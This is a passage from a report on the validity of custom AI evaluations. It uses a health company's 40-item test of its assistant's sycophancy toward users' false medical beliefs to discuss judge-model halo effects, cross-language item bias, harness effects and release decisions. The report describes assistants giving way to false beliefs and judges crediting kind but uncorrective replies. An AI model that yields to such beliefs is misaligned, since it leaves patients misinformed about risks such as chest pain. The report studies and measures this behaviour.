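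The study also used no human rater or second judge model to check DeepSeek-Chat V3's scores, so everything it reports about the items partly reflects how that model judges.

### How an overall impression becomes a factor

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. People who rate somebody on several qualities let their general opinion of the person influence every rating. The same thing in a judge model would be enough to produce a factor. Suppose a judge rates replies on six criteria that are really unrelated, and its overall impression of the reply accounts for half the variance of each rating (an invented figure). Any two ratings then correlate at 0.5, all six load at √0.5, or 0.71, on one factor, and the one-factor model fits perfectly. Alpha is

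(6 × 0.5) / (1 + 5 × 0.5) = 0.86

Doleh and colleagues report final alphas from 0.770 to 0.922, which correspond to average correlations between items of about 0.36 to 0.66. The judge's overall impression could produce correlations of roughly this size even if the nine constructs had no influence on the ratings. The design allows this because the judge appears to rate the six items of a dimension together, with its earlier ratings available to it.

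The first version of the instrument is evidence against a halo effect that strong. If an overall impression had dominated the ratings, the six Cognitive Load items would have correlated from the start, and they didn't. The judge can evidently give unrelated ratings when the items cover unrelated things. Nobody knows how much of the later correlation came from better items and how much from items that leave more room for a general impression.

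*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reports that language models used as judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance, and treats this as a failure of discriminant validity. It also finds that researchers have studied the judges' consistency extensively but their construct validity much less.

High correlations between criteria still don't prove a halo, because good essays tend to be good in several ways at once. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit of essay scoring, separates the two by looking at what a rater's scores for different traits still share after a statistical model has allowed for the quality of the essay. In a first comparison, this remainder averaged 0.26 for the judge models, while human raters of one set of essays were close to zero. That comparison was unfair, since the models and the people had rated under different conditions. When both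 scored the same traits and went through the same calibration, the result reversed:

| Essays | Judge models, median | Judge models, range | The two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

One of the two human raters had a halo at least as strong as any judge model's. Judge models do show a halo, and its strength varies a lot between them, but a team that replaces its judge model with one human rater may get a stronger halo.

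### Finding a halo in the health company's judge

Suppose the health company extends its scoring by having the judge model rate each reply from 1 to 5 on whether it corrects the belief, how clear it is and how kind it is. The staff find that the three ratings correlate strongly. They can find out why with a few simple checks.

The easiest option is to use separate calls, in which the judge rates one criterion at a time and never sees its other ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses such calls for its main results and cites earlier work, including research by Feuer and colleagues, that recommends them to avoid halo effects. If the correlations drop when the staff switch from joint to separate calls, joint rating was part of the cause. If they don't, a halo may remain, because the judge still reads the whole reply and the reply's tone can affect the rating for correction.

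The staff can also have a second judge model rate one of the criteria, much as Campbell and Fiske's matrix uses different methods to measure traits. If correction and kindness then correlate much less, part of the original correlation came from the first judge. This check would not detect a halo that both judges share. Shared errors are a realistic concern, since the subtitle of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* describes its two kinds of judge as "wrong in the same places".

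The staff should not put both judges' ratings into one factor analysis without adjusting them. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared ten judge models in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* and found that switching models could change leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points but rarely changed accuracy much. If one judge is lenient on everything and the other is strict, pooling their ratings creates a factor that reflects which judge gave the rating. Subtracting each judge's average on each criterion from that judge's ratings removes this factor.

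Human ratings help most if each person rates only one criterion. One clinician could judge whether 200 replies correct the belief while another judges how kind they are, so that neither person's general opinion of a reply can affect both of its scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores estimates how closely correction and kindness are related, and the staff can compare it with the correlation in the judge model's scores.

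Planted replies test the judge directly. The staff write replies that are good on one criterion and bad on the others, such as a warm message that leaves the false belief standing, and some that are bad on all three. These are the judge's average ratings (invented numbers):

| Planted reply | Correction | Clarity | Kindness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad on all three | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Only corrects the belief | 4.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
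| Only clear | 2.0 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Only kind | 2.9 | 1.8 | 4.8 |

Kindness alone raises the judge's rating for correction by 1.7 points, from 1.2 to 2.9, while a real correction raises it by 3.4 points, to 4.6. A kind reply that corrects nothing therefore gets half the credit for correcting the belief. This error is especially serious when the ratings are used to measure sycophancy.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) develops the same idea with controlled edits, some of which should change a judge's verdict and some of which shouldn't. It also reports that scoring rules that ignore the construct reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public data sets, which is a reason not to rely on agreement with existing labels instead. If the health company's judge agrees with 70% of some published labels, the staff should check how many of those labels reply length alone would reproduce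 before they count the agreement as evidence.

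## Does validity carry over to another model, setting or decision?

The health company gathered its evidence in English, on one product, for one release rule. Now a manager wants to translate the 40 items into Korean, and a second team wants to use them on a tool that summarises patients' messages for nurses. Wallach and colleagues hold that anyone who uses an instrument in a new context must re-examine its validity. Adcock and Collier advise researchers to claim validity at first only for the cases they examined. Some of the old evidence will still apply, but the staff have to work out which parts depended on the language, the product or the decision.

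### Adapting the test to a new language or product

Adcock and Collier wanted measures that work across countries and periods without ignoring the differences between them. They describe three ways to build one.

A researcher can look for the concept in a different place. Scholars had called the United States a "welfare laggard" because it had no large European-style programmes before the New Deal. Theda Skocpol objected that they had overlooked veterans' benefits and support for mothers and children. The nurses' tool poses a similar problem. It never talks to the patient, so a test that looks for agreement would put its sycophancy rate at 0%. But if a patient writes that her chest pain can't be serious because it comes and goes, the tool's summary can reflect her belief by recording "minor chest pain". The staff should therefore look for sycophancy in the summaries, which Adcock and Collier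 would call a context-specific domain of observation. The staff would also have to decide whether a patient who never uses the tool counts as "the user" in their definition.

A researcher can also use context-specific indicators. In a five-country study of political participation, Nie, Powell and Prewitt found that party membership meant roughly the same thing in four countries but something different in the United States, so they counted campaign work there instead. For the Korean test, the staff could drop myths that few Koreans believe and add local ones, such as the belief that sleeping with a fan on can kill. The judge model would also need Korean examples of tactful corrections. But the two scores would then come from different items, so a higher failure rate in Korean might only mean that the Korean beliefs are harder to correct.

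The third option is an adjusted common indicator, which applies one measure everywhere and corrects it for context. Moene and Wallerstein wanted to compare public spending on people outside the labour force. American public health spending went largely to such people, while other countries spent on everyone, so Moene and Wallerstein scaled down the other countries' figures. The company could run the same 40 items in both languages and subtract from each failure rate the share of medical facts that the assistant gets wrong when a user asks neutrally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it fails 35% of the items in English and 50% in Korean, and gets 12.5% and 30% of the neutral questions wrong. The adjusted rates are 22.5% and 20%, so the higher Korean failure rate may reflect poorer medical knowledge in Korean. The subtraction is crude because some failures may result from both poor knowledge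 and the behaviour being tested.

Adcock and Collier insist that researchers defend such adjustments and don't think adjusting always helps. Many scholars of democratisation deliberately apply one minimal definition everywhere. If the company's rule is that nobody with chest pain should leave without advice to get help, it should apply that rule without adjustment in every language.

### Equal models with unequal scores

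Suppose two assistants are equally sycophantic, and each gives way on 30% of false beliefs (all the numbers here are invented). One of the 40 items concerns a mother who thinks that Calpol, a British children's medicine, contains no paracetamol. Assistant A knows the brand and gives way in 30% of runs. Assistant B learned mostly from American text, doesn't recognise the name and accepts the mother's word in 85% of runs. If eight of the items mention British brands, B's score is (32 × 0.30 + 8 × 0.85) / 40, or 41%, against 30% for A. The company would wrongly conclude that B is more sycophantic.

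A and B are equally sycophantic but have different chances of failing the item. Psychologists call this differential item functioning (DIF), which means that a single item lacks measurement invariance. As a result, a difference between A's and B's scores can come from the items alone. Human questionnaires also often lack measurement invariance when language models answer them.

Different failure rates on one item don't establish DIF, because B might be more sycophantic. The staff have to compare A and B at equal levels of sycophancy, and they can only estimate those levels from other items. Analysts usually pick a set of "anchor" items that seem to work the same way for both groups, use them to put the groups on one scale, and test the remaining items for DIF. If every item disadvantages B equally, the anchors do too, and analysts can't detect the bias this way.

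An item with DIF may also be good. If A's developer trained it carefully on vaccines, A will do better on the vaccine items than its overall score predicts, and deleting those items would hide a real difference.

Comparisons with people need the same check. Suppose the company wants to claim that its assistant is less sycophantic than the nurses on a telephone helpline. A nurse may miss a false belief in a 400-word message because she is tired. She may ask a question before correcting anyone, which the scoring rule counts as leaving the belief uncorrected. After three false beliefs in a row, she will probably guess what is being tested, whereas the staff can start a new conversation with the assistant for every item. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* therefore treats invariance as a necessary condition for comparing populations. Models can differ from each other in this way too. *Psychometric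 Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) had models imitate people and found that 16 to 22 of 44 personality items had significantly different loadings, depending on which two models it compared.

### Two searches for items that shift

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested for differential item functioning (DIF) between English and translated versions of two benchmarks. About 100 models answered 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 general-knowledge questions in seven. To align the difficulty scales, the study used as anchors, for each language, the quarter of the items whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. Of the remaining items, 48.3% in mathematics and 31.8% in general knowledge were significantly harder or easier than in English. In Swahili, the figures were 63% and 69%.

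The average shift in the mathematics items was 1.14 logits, enough to change a 50% chance of a correct answer to 76% or 24%. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from particular items, which a team could retranslate or remove. Some items may have been flagged wrongly, because the test assumes that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally well. Other results from Dhar and colleagues show that some items separate them better than others, and that these differences change between languages.

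Translation changed the rankings of models less than it changed results on individual items. Dhar and colleagues selected half of the items by their difficulty in one language and compared the resulting ranking of new models with the full ranking in another language. The median correlation was 0.949 for mathematics and 0.877 for general knowledge. The company's evidence about which assistant is best may therefore carry over to Korean even if the percentages don't. However, all the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and neither benchmark measures anything like sycophancy, for which politeness matters more than it does for arithmetic. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* cites work by Xie and colleagues in which translating items from psychological scales changed models' scores by 5% to 20%.

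The anchors also limit what the company could learn from such an analysis. If the translator makes every Korean user sound like an elderly relative whom it would be rude to contradict, all 40 items shift together, the alignment removes the shift, and the test for DIF detects no problem. A bilingual clinician who read ten of the items would probably notice the problem.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF between five model families, including Llama and Qwen, on five benchmarks, after adjusting for each model's pattern of abilities. They kept the half of the items that differed least between families and used it to score models from publishers whose results had not been used in the selection. Random halves with the same mix of topics and difficulty served as a control.

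The overall rankings barely changed, but many models with close scores swapped places. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, 47.1% of pairs from different families that were within one percentage point of each other swapped, compared with 18.5% for a typical random half of the items. Three other benchmarks showed a similar excess and the fifth showed none. No family gained consistently, so the results aren't evidence that benchmarks in general favour Llama or Qwen. Pairs from the same family also swapped more often than chance predicts, so only part of the effect concerns families. Zheng and Yang don't claim that their selected items measure anything better than the full benchmark does.

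With only 12 assistants, the health company can't run analyses like these. It can run one assistant 20 times on each item in English and in Korean, and look for items where the gap between the English and Korean scores differs from the gap on other items. With so few runs, chance alone will produce a gap of more than 30 points on about two of the 40 items, so this is a way to choose which translations to reread.

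### A different harness, a different score

A harness is the software that gives a model its test tasks, controls what it can remember and collects its answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a player has to work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize published on 3 September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

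The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The two headline scores come from different levels of reasoning effort, but the gap is about as large at equal effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
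|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness also changes what a researcher would conclude about reasoning effort. Effort seems to affect the score a great deal with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the other one. Oddly, the score with the Standard harness is lower with a little reasoning than with none.

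OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI argues that evaluations should use the same settings as its products. It has an obvious interest in the higher score, but the argument is sound if the evaluation is meant to show how the product will perform. ARC Prize wants to compare models under identical conditions, and it now reports both scores.

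Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate the difference between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still a very large improvement.

ARC Prize also tried a third set-up, in which Astra could write and run its own code. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. The health company's assistant likewise combines a model with a page of instructions, a search tool and a filter that blocks some replies. If the staff send their 40 items straight to the model, they test the model alone, which no user will talk to directly.

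### When the evidence expires

Developers update models often, sometimes without telling anyone. Lin writes that reliability evidence "expires with each new version". The company's evidence expires at different times. The blueprint and the clinicians' ratings concern the items, so they remain good until users' beliefs change. The neutral versions of the items and the comparison with real conversations concern one assistant's replies, so the staff have to repeat both after an update. They also have to check each new version of the judge model against human labels, even if the assistant hasn't changed.

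A test can also become less useful for comparisons when scores approach the maximum. Astra's scores with the Provider Adapter all lie between 96.7% and 99.9%, so ARC-AGI-3 no longer shows much about which level of effort is better in that harness. A nearly perfect score doesn't justify a broader claim either. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world, and doesn't consider saturation proof of general intelligence. Similarly, if the health assistant passes all 40 items, its failure rate on beliefs of the same kind could still be as high as 7%, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. The staff would need harder items to measure any further improvement.

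Training on the items spoils them, and choosing between assistants by their scores does some of the same damage. Suppose the company builds ten versions that would each fail 35% of an endless supply of items, and releases the one with the best score. If their errors were independent, the winner would fail only about 23% of the test items on average, purely by luck. The real effect would be smaller, because all ten versions face the same items. The staff could detect it with a private second set of items that they use only on the winner.

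### From a score to a release

Michael Kane's method suits this problem because it begins with the decision. The team writes out every inference between a performance and the use of the score, states what each one assumes, and looks hardest at the most doubtful assumptions. Suppose a new version of the assistant fails 7 of the 40 items. It scores 17.5% and passes the company's rule. (The numbers are invented.)

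| Inference | What the company has to believe | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The judge model marked the 40 replies correctly | Two wrongly passed replies would put the score at 22.5%, over the limit |
| Generalisation | The assistant would do about as well on other beliefs from the same domain | The 95% interval runs from about 9% to 32% |
| Extrapolation | It treats real users as it treats the items | Real conversations are longer and messier |
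| Decision | Releasing any assistant that scores 20% or lower does more good than harm | Nobody has linked 20% to any amount of harm |

The staff can narrow the wide interval in the second row by testing 200 different beliefs. A supervised trial would help with the third row. The last inference is the weakest because the company has no evidence for it. The rule also treats seven failures about vitamins the same as seven failures about chest pain. Better evidence for the first three rows would show more clearly whether the assistant meets the rule's threshold, but the threshold would still be arbitrary.

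To support the decision, clinicians could identify the failures that might seriously hurt someone, and the company could set a separate, much stricter limit for those. The company should also consider what happens if it holds the assistant back, because people with a false belief about antibiotics will still ask someone, perhaps a chatbot that nobody has tested for sycophancy.

Once the staff's bonuses or deadlines depend on the rule, they will fix whatever the items test and neglect the rest. The link between the score and real conversations can then weaken, even if it was sound when they measured it. Kane's table is therefore worth redoing after the rule has been in force for a while.

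### Evidence that grows with the claim

Lin instead proposes that the amount of evidence needed should depend on how ambitious the claim is. A model used as a tool, such as the company's judge, needs the least. It has to be accurate against a given criterion, work with reworded prompts, and give sensible probabilities if it gives any. A claim about the model's own behaviour, such as "this assistant is sycophantic", also needs evidence that the score measures the construct and that the testing conditions didn't produce it. If the staff use a model to simulate their users, they have to show that it reproduces what real users do, even when the prompt changes. A claim that a model's inner workings explain something about human minds needs the most evidence, because similar answers can come from quite different processes.

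This is a useful caution for researchers, who can easily give a model a questionnaire and conclude too quickly that it is anxious. But Lin's scale measures how scientifically ambitious a claim is, and a modest claim can still carry a lot of risk. The company uses the judge model only as a tool, but if the judge passes replies that tell people to stop taking their insulin, the company may release a dangerous assistant. A theory about how models represent flattery is far more ambitious, but it could be wrong for years without hurting anybody. The company needs Lin's scale to find out what kinds of evidence a claim requires, and Kane's table to find out where an error would do the most damage.

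### What official guidance requires

The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for developers of models with "systemic risk". Under that chapter, developers should ensure that their evaluations have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Of these, external validity most closely concerns whether results carry over to other settings. Developers have a lot of room to decide what evidence would establish it, and the code doesn't require a separate case for construct validity. The chapter normally wouldn't apply to a company that only builds a health assistant on another developer's model.

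Under NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which is also voluntary, organisations should demonstrate that a system is "valid and reliable" and document how far the results generalise beyond the conditions of its development. Here, "valid" mainly means that the system does its intended job. Under a separate item, organisations should evaluate how well their metrics and testing processes work, which is closer to validity as this report uses the term. The health company could satisfy the framework's wording with a thin document or a thorough one. It could not learn from either text whether 40 items are enough.

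### Is validation too slow for custom tests?

An engineer might object that people build custom tests because they need an answer quickly. By the time the staff have recruited clinicians, run a trial and translated everything, the developer will have replaced the model and some of the evidence will no longer apply. Adcock and Collier accept part of this objection, since an indicator that captures the whole of a concept may be hard to use and expensive, and researchers have to judge when further improvement becomes counterproductive. Wallach and colleagues likewise expect cost and feasibility to shape both the definition and the instrument.

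People usually reply that effort should match the stakes. If the engineer only wants to choose between two drafts of the assistant's instructions, she can read all 80 replies herself, which takes under three hours at two minutes each. She will sometimes choose wrongly, but a mistake does little harm and she can reverse it the next day. The release decision affects thousands of people, so it justifies the clinicians and the trial. Much of that work is also reusable. The company writes its definition and blueprint once, and after each update a script can rerun the items and their neutral versions overnight.

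This reply depends on the score being used only for the decision it was made for. But the engineer's quick number may end up on a slide and then in a sales pitch, and the company may soon be telling hospitals that its assistant is "82.5% sycophancy-free". A note beside the score, such as "for comparing drafts, not for release", is easy to add, but whoever makes the slide can leave it out. It is safer for the company to require new evidence from anyone who wants to use the number for something else, as the 2014 *Standards* do for any test.
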